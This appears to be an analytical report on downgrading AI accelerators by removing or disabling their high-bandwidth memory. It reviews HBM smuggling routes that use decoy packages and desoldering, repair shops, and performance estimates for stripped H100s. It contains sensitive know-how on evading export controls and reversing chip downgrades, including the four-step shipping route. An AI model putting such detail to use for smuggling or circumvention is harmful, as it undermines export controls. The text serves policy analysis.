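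According to the law firm Covington, the rule requires an exporter to have a licence to send a memory stack to China if the stack's bandwidth divided by its area is more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The bureau will normally refuse a licence if the recipient is a Chinese company. All the HBM in production at the time was above that threshold.

This limit applies to loose stacks. A stack packaged with a processor falls under other parts of the export rules, which depend on how fast the processor is. According to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*, a technical note in the rule excludes packages that combine HBM and logic "where the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing".

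The exclusion probably seemed sensible because the United States already restricted powerful AI chips, and without the exclusion every slow processor with HBM beside it would have needed a licence too. But it also let anyone avoid the licence requirement by putting very fast memory beside a very slow processor.

The bureau blocked the simplest version of this workaround: export controls still apply to HBM if the only logic die attached to it is a control interface for the memory. Every stack already has a base die of roughly that kind, so without this provision an exporter could have called a bare stack a processor package.

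It is less clear whether a package with a real but useless processor qualifies for the exclusion. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* describes the rules as depending only on the processor's performance, which would make such exports legal. TechRadar points out that processing is hardly the dominant function of a package whose value lies almost entirely in its memory. If that reading is right, the exports broke the rule as written, and enforcement failed.

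### The CoAsia, Faraday and SPIL case

The best-known case became public in April 2025. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an article for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, described a route with four steps:

1. CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, shipped HBM2E, an older generation of the memory, to Faraday, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for other firms.
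2. Faraday had SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging company, put the memory in a package beside a cheap logic die. The die used a 16-nanometre process, which was several generations old.
3. Faraday shipped the packages to China.
4. Chinese companies could then recover the memory by desoldering it.

Patel and colleagues considered the shipments technically legal. They also suspected that the companies had made the memory easy to extract, for example by using very weak solder with a low melting point. In their view, the parts were packaged only "in the loosest way possible".

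They do not name a solder. Tin-bismuth, a common low-temperature type, melts at about 138°C, compared with 217°C for ordinary lead-free solder. From room temperature, a workshop would have to heat the package by about 113 degrees instead of 192. This would reduce the mismatch in expansion between the silicon and the substrate by about two-fifths, which would lower the risk of warping or cracking.

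Low-temperature solder alone would not make the memory easy to remove, because ordinary underfill would still hold the stack in place. If the memory did come off easily, the packages probably had little or no underfill.

The published evidence that anyone in China removed working memory stacks from the packages is indirect. Patel and colleagues point to CoAsia's revenue, which rose sharply in 2025 just after the export rule came into force. That fits a sudden rise in memory sales, but it can't establish whether the stacks were later removed in working condition. The analysts are guessing that the scheme would have relied on weak solder.

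Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei, the Chinese company that makes the Ascend AI chips and needs large amounts of HBM. TechRadar also quotes Faraday's president, Steve Wang, who told the Taipei Times: "It is impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering."

Wang had an obvious interest in saying this, but for an ordinary package it is close to what independent engineers believe. Cloutier and colleagues used almost the same words about dies held in place by underfill. Wang was probably close to the truth if SPIL built the packages in the normal way, which would have made them very poorly suited to smuggling memory, but wrong if they were as loose as Patel and colleagues suspected. An X-ray and a cross-section of one package would probably show which is true, but neither side seems to have published them.

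By September 2025 SemiAnalysis thought the route had closed. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) noted that the revenue figures, the same kind of evidence that had first suggested the trade, had returned to normal. They credited the firm's own work in exposing the scheme, first privately in January and later in public. They called the decoy chips "non-functional" and warned that HBM might still be reaching China in other ways.

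In February 2026, Erich Grunewald and Raghav Akula repeated this judgement in AI Frontiers, but thought others would probably try something similar. They wanted the Bureau of Industry and Security to warn chipmakers and packaging companies to watch for orders in which HBM was packaged to come off easily.

### The trade in 2026

The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reported that by November 2026 the technique had "begun to catch on among smugglers". According to Stan's (2026) summary of that investigation in *HBM smuggling*, one smuggler owns a chip design firm whose processors are too weak for any data centre to buy but give the firm a reason to order top-grade HBM.

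Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia bond Samsung and SK hynix memory to these processors. The finished packages go to Hong Kong under the export code for a processor, and couriers and commuters carry them into mainland China in luggage and car boots. Workshops then heat the packages until the solder softens, lift off the memory and throw the processors away.

Many of the stacks crack or warp. TechRadar cites a report in the Seoul Economic Daily that the damage comes from too much heat or from heating too quickly. The report also says failure rates are high, but nobody has published a figure.

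Smugglers can afford to ruin a lot of the memory because it is so valuable. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that the price of a stack of HBM3E, a recent generation, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. If a smuggler spent $1,000 to buy, package and carry each stack, they would break even at that price with three stacks in four ruined. The trade could therefore thrive even if the removal process were far too unreliable for a manufacturer.

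The evidence is somewhat better than in 2025. The Information spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and other people familiar with Huawei's supply chain, while SemiAnalysis relied partly on sales figures. Both describe the same method, used on different routes. Stan, TechRadar and Tom's Hardware all take their accounts of the workshops from The Information, so they do not corroborate its report. TechRadar notes that The Information's report gives no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. Samsung and SK hynix told The Information that they follow the export rules, and SK hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020.

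Teardowns have found Samsung and SK hynix memory inside Huawei's Ascend 910C, but they do not establish whether any of it had been desoldered. Chinese companies bought millions of stacks before the ban took effect, and the memory could have come from that stockpile.

### Packages designed to come apart

Even if every detail of the smuggling reports is true, the decoy packages are poor evidence of how easily memory can be removed from an H100. Whoever ordered them wanted the memory to come off again, and could choose solder, underfill and mould compound that made this easier. The reports on the 2026 trade do not mention special solder, but a smuggler who owned the chip design firm would have had good reason to ask for it. Nvidia had no reason to make the memory removable, and needed joints that would last for years in a hot data centre.

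The reports also provide no evidence about whether a processor survives the removal of its memory, which is the main thing a government would want to know. The smugglers kept the memory and discarded the processor, whereas a downgrade has to keep the processor working. A workshop could crack the interposer or overheat the logic die without losing money, and nobody had a reason to switch on the decoy processor afterwards.

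They are more useful as a warning about the removed stacks. If workshops in Shenzhen can recover even some working HBM with heat and hand tools, the stacks that a government melts off surplus chips may still work and be worth stealing.

### Why manufacturers test first

The companies that build ordinary packages appear to have no good way to replace a bad stack. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Updates Policy, Requires Full Testing of HBM Stacks* (2025) cites a report from the South Korean news outlet TheElec that memory makers had been sending stacks to TSMC and other packaging plants without fully testing them. One faulty stack could ruin the whole package, including a good GPU. Nvidia reportedly responded by requiring memory makers to test every stack fully before shipping it.

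A simple calculation shows why this matters more as packages grow. Suppose that 99 per cent of stacks work and that faults occur independently. The chance that all the stacks in a package work is:

- for an H100 with five stacks, 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent;
- for a B200 with eight stacks, 0.99⁸, or about 92 per cent.

A fault rate of only 1 per cent per memory stack would spoil about one B200 in thirteen. If the packaging plant could cheaply replace the bad stack, it could save most of those packages, and full testing beforehand would matter less.

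The policy is only indirect evidence about removal, because a packaging plant also has to fit a new stack and sell the result. TheElec's report gives no reason to think that removing a stack would destroy the GPU. It does suggest that TSMC, despite its expertise with these packages, had no replacement process cheap enough to make untested memory acceptable.

### Repair shops in Shenzhen

Outside the manufacturers, AI chip repair firms are the most likely to have learned to replace HBM. The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100* summarises a Reuters investigation into this business. The chips are in China despite the US export ban, and Nvidia can't legally repair them there. Many have been running continuously for years and fail often.

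One company had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it moved into AI chips in late 2024. It now handles up to 500 AI chips a month and has a 256-server test area that imitates a data centre. Another company repairs as many as 200 a month and charges about 10 per cent of the chip's original price.

These are serious operations, but The Decoder's summary does not mention HBM. A repair might involve replacing a power component on the circuit board, replacing a connector or working on the package itself, and the monthly totals are not broken down by type. HBM faults are a common cause of GPU failure in large data centres, so the shops probably see many of them. They may replace the memory or return those chips as beyond repair. A breakdown of repairs by type, including the share of HBM faults fixed, would be among the most useful evidence on this subject.

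### A firm that advertises stack replacement

One company, Ensei, claims in an advertisement titled *H100 failed?* that it can replace individual HBM stacks on the H100 and H200. Ensei is registered in Hong Kong and has repair operations in Japan. Its repairs of all kinds cost between $2,000 and $8,000, with HBM work towards the top of the range, and take one to two weeks. It gives a 90-day warranty and charges only a $350 diagnostic fee if it can't fix the board.

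If the claim is true, Ensei is removing a memory stack from an ordinary Nvidia package without destroying the processor, then bonding a new stack in the same place. This would be very important because the same steps would be enough to downgrade an accelerator and for a cheater to reverse the downgrade.

Ensei's claim has little support so far. Its advertisement contains no success rate, test results or pictures of a repaired package. The company promises customers X-ray images and a repair report, so it should have such evidence if it has done the work.

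Ensei's technical description is also odd, because it says it replaces the stacks by "BGA rework". A ball grid array (BGA) is the pattern of fairly large solder balls that connects many chip packages to a circuit board. Repairers routinely melt those balls, lift off the whole package and fit another. The same tools and methods would not be enough to replace an HBM stack, which is attached by much smaller microbumps set in underfill.

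Ensei may be using a familiar term loosely, or it may be doing something simpler. The advertisement also offers "HBM reflow", and reflow normally means remelting existing joints to try to mend a cracked one. This could restore a faulty memory connection, at least for a while, without removing a stack. Ensei also offers to repair boards at the customer's data centre. That is plausible for a broken connector but would be remarkable for HBM, since the technician would have to align thousands of microbumps about a tenth of a millimetre apart.

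An H200 uses HBM3E. At the Shenzhen price of $4,000, a new stack would account for half the price of an $8,000 repair, so the cost of the memory doesn't rule out the service. Ensei says it can get parts through suppliers in China.

Someone with a broken H100 could test the claim quite cheaply. They would need to confirm that one particular stack was faulty, X-ray the package, pay for the repair, then X-ray it again and run a long memory test. One success would prove that replacement is possible. A government interested in downgrading chips would learn more by sending 20 or 30 boards for repair and counting how many came back working.

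### Salvage during the memory shortage

Memory was scarce and expensive in 2026, which gave companies a strong reason to reuse old parts. *How bad is the memory crunch?* (Moon, 2026) reports that some new budget phones may contain memory chips recovered from used ones. In this process, called reballing, workers melt the solder under the old chip, lift the chip off, give it new solder balls and attach it to a new phone (Tom's Hardware, *Memory shortage spurs smartphone makers to melt used memory off old devices*). The use of reballing in phones is expected to double by 2027.

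Similarly, Google takes DDR4, an older type of ordinary server memory, out of retired servers and connects it to new AI servers through a special interface, according to XenoSpectrum's *退役サーバーからDDR4を回収 Googleがメモリ供給防衛へ踏み込む* (2026). Nikhil Cherian, who works on supply chains at Google's parent company, described the practice at an industry conference in Taiwan in September. Google has not said exactly where the old memory goes in the new servers, and there is no sign that it replaces HBM.

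In both cases the memory was fairly easy to detach. A phone's memory chip usually has a few hundred solder balls, and DDR4 modules pull out of a socket. But reports of salvaged HBM all seem to involve the smugglers' decoy packages.

The eight HBM3E stacks on a B200 would be worth $32,000 in Shenzhen if they all came off in working order. It is a little surprising, then, that the smugglers pay for entirely new packages and carry them across a border when they could apparently look for dead accelerators nearby and strip those. Perhaps working stacks can rarely be recovered from ordinary packages.

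Other explanations are possible. A working accelerator is probably worth more intact than as parts. Most accelerators old enough to be retired carry earlier generations of HBM, which newer chips may not be able to use. When an accelerator has failed, the memory may well be the faulty part.

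## What a chip can compute with no high-bandwidth memory

If a factory removes the high-bandwidth memory from an H100 without damaging the logic die, the chip may still not start, because Nvidia wrote its start-up software for a processor with memory attached. If it does start, it has about 116 MB of its own memory instead of 80 GB, and all other data has to come from outside the package. No one has published a test of a stripped chip, so its speed can only be estimated from the specifications.

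### Starting up without memory

The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the B200 to the next one, Blackwell. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how both start:

1. When the power comes on, a small security processor inside the GPU runs code from permanent read-only memory.
2. The driver, a program on the server's CPU that controls the GPU, waits for the security processor to finish.
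3. The driver sends it a message giving the location of the next piece of firmware, the cryptographic signature for that firmware, and the position of a reserved region in the GPU's local memory.
4. The security processor checks the signature and starts the firmware, which loads the management program that runs the GPU.

The memory itself also has to be set up. On Ampere, the generation before Hopper, a start-up script sets the memory controllers' timings before the driver loads, and most of the GPU is unusable until the script finishes, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Device Initialization (devinit)*. The firmware then overwrites the memory to prepare its error correction, according to the same documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*. An H100 probably does something similar. Without the memory stacks, these steps might fail or never finish.

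The reserved region is a more definite obstacle. A 2025 version of the Linux kernel's open driver for Nvidia GPUs reserves 1 MB for display data and another 1 MB for power management by counting back from the end of local memory. On a chip with no local memory, the count would start at zero and give a negative address. The management program also needs protected memory to work in, and Hubbard (2026), an Nvidia engineer, submitted a patch that enlarges this area for Hopper and later chips.

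But Nvidia's software may be able to run a GPU that has no memory of its own. A driver file for Hopper and Blackwell (Nvidia, 2026) includes settings that would put the reserved region in the server's main memory instead, "for systems without VRAM" (the GPU's local memory). The start-up message has a place for these settings, but the driver leaves them at zero and so does not use the option. The option may be meant for products like Nvidia's GB10, a Blackwell chip whose GPU shares the CPU's memory.

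An older Nvidia driver, with a copyright notice that runs to 2023, checks whether a GPU has "zero FB", has "broken FB" or is in a cache-only mode. FB stands for framebuffer, Nvidia's internal word for VRAM, as Nvidia developer Timur Tabi (2026) explained on a Linux mailing list. If the driver finds any of these conditions, it skips setting up a tool for copying data and continues. It also skips creating its main pool of local memory if the pool's size would be zero. A cache-only mode sounds very close to what a chip stripped of its high-bandwidth memory would need.

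This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same check covers simulated chips and test hardware, and the driver logs all of them as an "unsupported platform". Nvidia's engineers may use these modes mainly to test a design before its memory works. The check also does not show that the H100's own firmware would get far enough for the driver to take over.

A stripped H100 therefore probably does not run with its existing firmware, but Nvidia could probably get it running by writing and signing firmware that skips the memory set-up. Anyone else would have to defeat the signature check or find settings that the existing firmware accepts.

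If Nvidia never released such firmware, a stripped chip might be almost as useless as a destroyed one. But it would then have no civilian value, which is the main reason to strip chips instead of shredding them. Any agreement meant to keep the chips useful therefore requires Nvidia to sign firmware that starts them. A cheater can use that firmware too, so it is safest to assume that a stripped chip will start.

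### The memory and links that remain

An H100 has 132 cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. Nvidia's *Hopper Tuning Guide* and 2022 Hot Chips conference slides give the sizes of the memory built into the logic die.

| On-chip memory | Each core | Whole chip |
|---|---|---|
| Level-2 cache | Shared by all cores | 50 MB |
| Level-1 cache and shared memory | 256 KB | 33 MB |
| Registers | 256 KB | 33 MB |

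The total of 116 MB is about 1/700 of the 80 GB in the HBM. Programs cannot use all of it for storage, because the registers hold the numbers each core is working on. A program can directly control up to 228 KB of the 256 KB of level-1 memory in each core, or about 30 MB across the chip. The hardware mostly controls what stays in the level-2 cache.

Everything else has to arrive over a link, ordinarily PCIe, the standard connection between a server's CPU and its add-on devices. The H100 uses fifth-generation PCIe, which carries 64 GB/s in each direction. The often advertised figure of 128 GB/s is the sum of both directions, but a chip that is mostly reading can use only one of them.

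The H100 also has NVLink, Nvidia's faster connection between chips. The 900 GB/s on the Hot Chips slides is again a total for both directions, so the chip can receive 450 GB/s. In an ordinary H100 server, though, NVLink connects to other GPUs, so it provides no access to a large memory if their HBM has been removed too.

The hard case is Grace-Hopper, a module in which Nvidia joins an H100-type GPU to a Grace CPU with a link that carries 450 GB/s in each direction. The CPU has up to 480 GB of LPDDR5X, a type of memory common in phones and laptops, in separate packages on the module. Removing the HBM leaves this memory and the link in place, and the GPU can read the memory about seven times as fast as it could over PCIe. The memory may be slightly slower than the link, since the 480 GB version supplies about 384 GB/s. To downgrade one of these modules properly, a government would also have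 to remove the CPU's memory or cut the link.

Grace-Blackwell modules have a similar link, but in the GB200 two B200-type GPUs share one CPU. The CPU's memory supplies up to 512 GB/s, so each GPU gets about 256 GB/s if both are busy. Each GPU also does arithmetic about two and a half times as fast as an H100. A stripped GB200 would therefore have much less memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed than a stripped Grace-Hopper.

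### Counting operations per byte

Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations a program does for each byte it fetches from memory. If the intensity is low, the processor spends most of its time waiting for data. A program's speed is at most the processor's peak speed or the memory bandwidth multiplied by the arithmetic intensity, whichever is smaller.

The version of the H100 in most large servers, called SXM, can do 989 trillion operations per second on BF16 numbers, a 16-bit format common in AI. Nvidia sometimes advertises nearly twice that, but the higher figure applies only when half the numbers in one matrix are zeros in a set pattern. The HBM supplies 3.35 TB/s, so to run at full speed the chip must do about 295 operations (989 ÷ 3.35) for each byte it reads from HBM.

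The same division gives the requirement for the slower links. The last column shows how many tokens per second the chip could generate for one user with a 70 GB model, such as one with 70 billion one-byte weights.

| Source of the data | Bandwidth into the chip | Operations per byte for full speed | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3,350 GB/s | 295 | 48 |
| Grace-Hopper CPU link | 450 GB/s | 2,200 | 6 |
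| PCIe | 64 GB/s | 15,500 | 0.9 |

The token figures come from dividing the bandwidth by 70 GB, the amount the chip reads for each token. The chip does only two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition, so even an intact H100 is far below the 295 operations per byte it needs to reach its full computing speed. A stripped chip on PCIe would take more than a second per token, about 52 times as long as an intact one. A 500-token answer would take over nine minutes instead of about ten seconds.

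Serving many users at once makes better use of the link, because the chip can use each weight for all of them before fetching the next. But users cannot share conversation records, because each has a different one. In a model with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, a record takes about 0.33 MB per token of conversation. With 100 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, a chip on PCIe would read 70 GB of weights and 33 GB of records at every step. Each step would take 1.6 seconds and produce 100 tokens, or about 62 per second in total.

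More users would raise the total further, but only to about 195 tokens per second for conversations of this length, because reading the records alone would then use all of the link's bandwidth. For conversations ten times as long, the limit is about 20 tokens per second. An intact server can also handle many users at once, and it reads their records 52 times as fast. Stripped chips might still be of some use for generating text in bulk when nobody is waiting for it, but they would be very inefficient.

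Jobs whose data fits on the chip avoid the problem. A small image-recognition network with 25 million weights takes 25 MB at one byte each, so an H100 could keep it in cache and run it quickly. Some simulations and code-breaking tasks do a lot of arithmetic on little data. Jobs like these are probably the best uses for a stripped chip, although some of them are not civilian.

### How fast it could multiply large matrices

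Training a model or reading a long prompt differs from generating text because the chip processes thousands of tokens together. Most of the work is therefore multiplying large matrices, and the chip can reuse each number many times after fetching it, though the size of its on-chip memory limits how many times.

Suppose the chip computes a matrix product one square tile at a time and keeps the unfinished tile in the level-2 cache.

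1. Each unfinished result takes 4 bytes, so 50 MB holds 12.5 million of them. That is a square with about 3,536 results on each side.
2. The chip fetches one column of 3,536 numbers from the first matrix and one row of 3,536 from the second. At 2 bytes each, this comes to about 14,100 bytes.
3. It multiplies every number in the column by every number in the row and adds the products to the tile. This takes 2 × 3,536², or about 25 million operations.
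4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the tile is complete, then writes the tile out and starts another.

The chip does 25 million operations for 14,100 bytes, or about 1,770 per byte. A tile with *m* results on each side allows *m*/2 operations per byte, so a chip needs four times the memory to double its arithmetic intensity.

The H100 needs 15,500 operations per byte to run at full speed over PCIe, so 1,770 operations per byte allows at most about 11 per cent of its peak. That is about 113 trillion operations per second, close to the peak speed of the V100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2017. Over the Grace-Hopper link, the upper bound is about 80 per cent, or 69 per cent if the CPU's memory supplies only 384 GB/s. Switching to 8-bit numbers does not change these percentages much, because it halves the data but doubles the peak speed.

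Real software would fall short of this. The tile cannot fill the whole cache because the incoming numbers also need room, and the hardware may push part of the tile out before the chip has finished using it. A programmer who used only the 30 MB of directly controlled memory would get about 1,370 operations per byte, or 9 per cent of peak over PCIe. PCIe also rarely reaches its rated speed. Eight GPUs reading at 64 GB/s each would need 512 GB/s from the server's main memory, which is close to the limit for a typical server with two CPUs.

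The bound is also too low because it leaves out the registers and the level-1 memory. If all 116 MB of on-chip memory could hold results, the chip could do about 2,690 operations per byte, enough to reach 17 per cent of peak over PCIe.

It also treats each chip as working alone, which matters more. Eight H100s joined by NVLink could share one 400 MB tile of 10,000 by 10,000 results. Each number would cross PCIe once and reach the other chips over NVLink. This allows 5,000 operations per byte, so the bound rises from 11 to about 32 per cent. Each chip would receive about 180 GB/s over NVLink, well within its 450 GB/s limit. The calculation assumes every GPU has its own full-speed path to main memory, which some servers lack. Even so, a government that wants stripped chips to be slow should probably remove the NVLink connections between them too.

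### Whether pretraining needs HBM

Some commentators on Huawei's memory shortage argue that a chip needs HBM to generate text but not to pretrain a model or read a prompt. Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict huge amounts of existing text. On this view, a country with plenty of logic dies and no HBM could still pretrain large models at several times the normal cost.

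The calculations mostly support this. Removing HBM makes text generation about 52 times slower over PCIe, whereas large matrix multiplication could in principle keep between a tenth and a third of the chip's peak speed. Training on intact H100s often reaches only about 40 per cent of peak, so pretraining could slow down less than these fractions suggest. For a Grace-Hopper without HBM, the upper bound on speed is well above 40 per cent of peak, so it might pretrain models almost as fast as before.

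The weights, at least, do not have to stay in HBM during training. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) kept the whole model in the server's main memory and sent it to the GPU one layer at a time. While the GPU worked on one layer, the software fetched the next and sent back finished gradients, which indicate how training should change each weight. It trained models of up to 120 billion weights on one H200 with 1.5 TB of main memory. With a model of 14 billion weights, it was 1.84 times as fast as an established program that also stores data in main memory. It also trained a model of 7 billion weights on texts of 512,000 tokens, using a single Grace-Hopper module.

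The H200 in the main experiment still had all 141 GB of its HBM, which was plenty of room for the current layer, the next layer and the intermediate results. In a 70-billion-weight model with 80 layers, one layer takes about 1.75 GB in BF16, or 35 times the capacity of the H100's level-2 cache. On a chip without HBM, the software would have to split every layer into many small pieces and also move the intermediate results on and off the chip.

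Training has to save some of these intermediate results, called activations, on the forward pass through the model and use them again on the backward pass. This is one objection to pretraining without HBM, but activations take a lot of space and little bandwidth. If the chip saves only the input to each layer and recalculates the rest, a model with 80 layers and 8,192 two-byte values per layer saves about 1.3 MB per token, which takes 20 microseconds to send over PCIe. The arithmetic for that token takes about 5 milliseconds at 11 per cent of peak, roughly 250 times as long. A batch of 100,000 tokens would need about 130 GB of main memory, which a large server has.

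The smaller steps between matrix multiplications could add more memory traffic if the software sends a layer's values out to main memory and back for each step. Every trip carries about 16 KB per token in each direction. The matrix multiplications in the same layer need about 1 MB per token, so a dozen unnecessary trips would add about a fifth to the traffic. Good software would combine the steps while the data is still on the chip.

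The GPU never has to store the optimizer state, though its size is another common objection. Optimizer state is the set of running averages, usually two per weight, that training uses to decide how far to change each weight, and it takes up far more space than the model. In *Horizon-LM* (2026), the CPU stores the weights, gradients and running averages and makes all the updates, while the GPU only runs the model forwards and backwards. The stored data takes 12 bytes per weight, so a 70-billion-weight model needs 840 GB of main memory. At the same rate, a 120-billion-weight model needs 1.44 TB, which just fits in the machine that Yuan and colleagues used.

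The software effort is a more serious obstacle, but a temporary one. Ordinary AI programs are written for chips with tens of gigabytes of fast local memory, and a developer would have to rewrite the routines for nearly every operation. Many recent models also use only some of their weights for each token, so the software would need much larger batches to get enough use out of each weight. A company with other chips available would have little reason to do this work, but a state with 90,000 stripped accelerators might, since it would only have to do it once.

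A better objection is that pretraining alone no longer produces a leading model. Developers follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a huge number of attempted answers and training rewards the good ones. Stripped chips are worst at generating text, so they would do poorly both at writing these answers and at running the finished model for users.

That may not help much if the agreement lets each country keep some intact chips, which could do the generating while the stripped ones did the pretraining. A country might keep 10,000 intact H100s and strip 90,000. If its software reached half of the 11 per cent bound on the stripped chips, and intact chips reached 40 per cent of peak, the stripped chips could do as much pretraining as about 13,000 intact ones, more than doubling the country's pretraining capacity. Nobody has shown that software can reach even half the bound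 on a stripped H100, but an agreement should not treat these chips as having no computing capacity.

### Chips designed to work without HBM

Some companies design AI chips without HBM. They store the model in SRAM, the fast memory used in the H100's caches, and spread it over many chips if necessary. This makes generation very fast because the weights stay on the chips.

Groq's first chip had 230 MB of SRAM, which it could read at about 80 TB/s, more than 20 times the speed of the H100's HBM. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in late 2025, and the Groq 3 chip it announced in March 2026 has about 500 MB. Cerebras makes each chip from a whole wafer, which gives its WSE-3 44 GB of SRAM.

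| Chip | On-chip memory | Chips needed to hold a 70 GB model |
|---|---|---|
| Stripped H100, level-2 cache only | 50 MB | 1,400 |
| Stripped H100, all on-chip memory | 116 MB | About 600 |
| Groq, first generation | 230 MB | About 300 |
| Groq 3 | 500 MB | 140 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 2 |

These chip counts are minimums, because each chip also needs room for conversation records and its current work. Groq reportedly used 576 of its first chips to run a model with 70 billion weights. The H100 figure of 600 is unrealistic because it leaves no registers free for arithmetic, so 1,400 is a more useful estimate.

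In principle, a large group of stripped H100s could generate text quickly. Each chip would hold a small part of the model in its cache and pass its results to the others. One layer of the 80-layer model takes 875 MB at one byte per weight, so it would occupy about 18 chips in at least three servers. If the chips exchanged results twice per layer and each exchange took 20 microseconds, the delays would add up to 3.2 milliseconds per token. The group could then produce at most about 300 tokens per second for one user, several times as many as a single intact H100.

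Unlike Groq's and Cerebras's hardware and software, Nvidia's H100 was not designed for this kind of work. Its level-2 cache is meant to hold temporary copies of data, so a program would have to stop the hardware from discarding the weights. The record of a 10,000-token conversation would fill the caches of another 66 chips.

The main protection is the number of chips each copy of the model needs. A country with 100,000 stripped H100s could hold about 70 copies this way. With intact H100s it could hold 100,000, one on each chip.

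## Removing some stacks, or switching them off

To downgrade a chip without removing all its memory stacks, a government could leave one or two in place, or leave them all and electronically block access to most of the memory. Both options are gentler on the processor than full removal and leave a more useful chip, but a cheater could also get more out of it.

### An H100 with one stack left

An H100 that keeps one of its five working stacks has 16 GB of memory instead of 80 GB. Its bandwidth falls in the same proportion, from 3.35 to 0.67 TB/s, because each stack has its own wires to the processor. The figures below are upper limits calculated from the specifications.

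| | Five stacks | One stack | No stacks, PCIe only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 670 GB/s | 64 GB/s |
| Operations per byte for full speed | 295 | 1,480 | 15,500 |
| Large matrix multiplication, share of peak | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| Tokens per second, 8 GB model | 420 | 84 | 8 |
| Tokens per second, 70 GB model | 48 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The one-stack chip would run small models well. At one byte per weight, a model with 8 billion weights fills half the memory and could generate 84 tokens per second for one user, which is faster than most people read. *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026) calculates that a model with 32 billion weights needs 16 GB even at half a byte per weight. That would leave no memory for the conversation, so the largest practical model is somewhat smaller.

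A one-stack H100 could also run scientific simulations. niconiconi's *All GB/s without FLOPS*, a review of an Nvidia card, includes a test of a fluid-flow program that moved about 153 bytes for each cell it updated. If the one-stack H100 used its bandwidth as efficiently as that card did, it could update about 3,400 million cells per second, compared with 2,108 million for the RTX 3060, a gaming card.

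A single one-stack chip is hardly better than a fully stripped one at running a 70 GB model, because most of the weights still have to arrive over PCIe. But eight one-stack H100s in a server can pool their memory, which gives them 128 GB and lets them generate up to 77 tokens per second for one user. Loading the model leaves 58 GB for conversation records, compared with 570 GB in an intact server, so they could serve about a tenth as many users. A country with 100,000 one-stack H100s could run 12,500 copies of the model this way, compared with about 70 copies held in cache if the chips were fully stripped.

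Pretraining is a bigger problem, because removing stacks would slow it only somewhat. With one stack, an H100 needs 1,480 operations per byte of memory traffic to run at full speed, and its level-2 cache allows about 1,770. To match the 40 per cent of peak that training often reaches on intact chips, it would need only about 590 operations per byte and less than 6 MB of cache. Training would still slow down because some smaller steps between the matrix multiplications would take up to five times as long.

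The small memory on each chip would not prevent pretraining either. Developers already split large models across many chips, and a hundred chips with one 16 GB stack each have 1,600 GB in total, nearly twice the 840 GB needed to train a model with 70 billion weights.

Leaving even one stack in place therefore undoes most of the limit on pretraining. An agreement that left any in place would also have to restrict the links between chips so that they could not work together on a large model.

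### Starting the chip and filling the gaps

The main technical advantage of leaving a stack in place is that the chip should start more easily, because the firmware and driver have real memory to set up.

Nvidia has also run one processor design with different numbers of stacks. The GA100, the die in its A100 accelerator, comes with four to six stacks, according to Kate's *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (2026). Chipmakers do this partly to avoid waste. They switch off faulty cores or memory connections and sell the chip as a lesser model, as Ernicke explains in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU*. Sometimes they switch off working parts too, to keep a cheap product from competing with an expensive one.

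No H100 on sale uses only one of its six memory positions, so a one-stack version would probably need new settings from Nvidia. A GPU normally spreads neighbouring addresses across all its stacks. If four were missing and the firmware did not account for it, there would be gaps throughout the memory rather than one missing block at the end. Supporting a single stack would still be a smaller change than making the chip start with no memory at all.

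The empty positions may need dummies like the one in the H100's sixth position, to keep the heat sink level and the package flat. If a single stack were left on one side of the logic die, the heat sink could tilt and touch the processor unevenly, and part of the processor would run hotter. A silicon dummy also replaces some of the stiffness that the stacks gave the interposer and, unlike resin, expands with heat at the same rate as the logic die.

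A dummy has no wiring, so it should be cheap to make, but its top has to be level with the parts beside it. If an operator mills an older 720-micron stack down to the 100 to 150 microns suggested by circuit-board repair, the dummy would have to be about 570 to 620 microns thick, minus the thickness of the glue. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on an accelerator.

Dummy stacks would make inspection slightly harder, because they look much like working stacks from above. An X-ray should distinguish them by the many vertical copper connections that only working stacks have.

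Removing only some of the stacks doesn't save much work. An H100 would need four removals instead of five, and the operator would have to protect the remaining stack, as well as the processor, from heat and vibration.

### Nvidia's locked mining card

Disabling memory electronically requires no milling. The manufacturer changes the firmware, or sets fuses (tiny elements that permanently store a setting) inside the chip, so that the processor can't use some of its memory. This is quick and doesn't endanger the interposer, and the manufacturer could do it to millions of chips. If the agreement ended, the manufacturer might also be able to restore the disabled memory.

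The best evidence about how well such locks hold comes from the CMP 170HX, a card that Nvidia launched in 2021 for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It contains the same GA100 die as the A100, which was then Nvidia's top data-centre GPU. To stop buyers from using it as a cheap A100, Nvidia restricted almost everything that mining did not need. niconiconi measured the results in 2023:

- The card had 8 GB of usable memory, although the package contains about 80 GB.
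- It did only 0.39 trillion operations per second with the combined multiply-and-add instruction that most scientific software uses. That is slower than a GPU from 15 years earlier.
- It exchanged data with the CPU at 0.85 GB/s, and NVLink did not work.

Nvidia left the memory's speed unchanged because mining depends on it. The card read its memory at 1,355 GB/s, about as fast as an A100.

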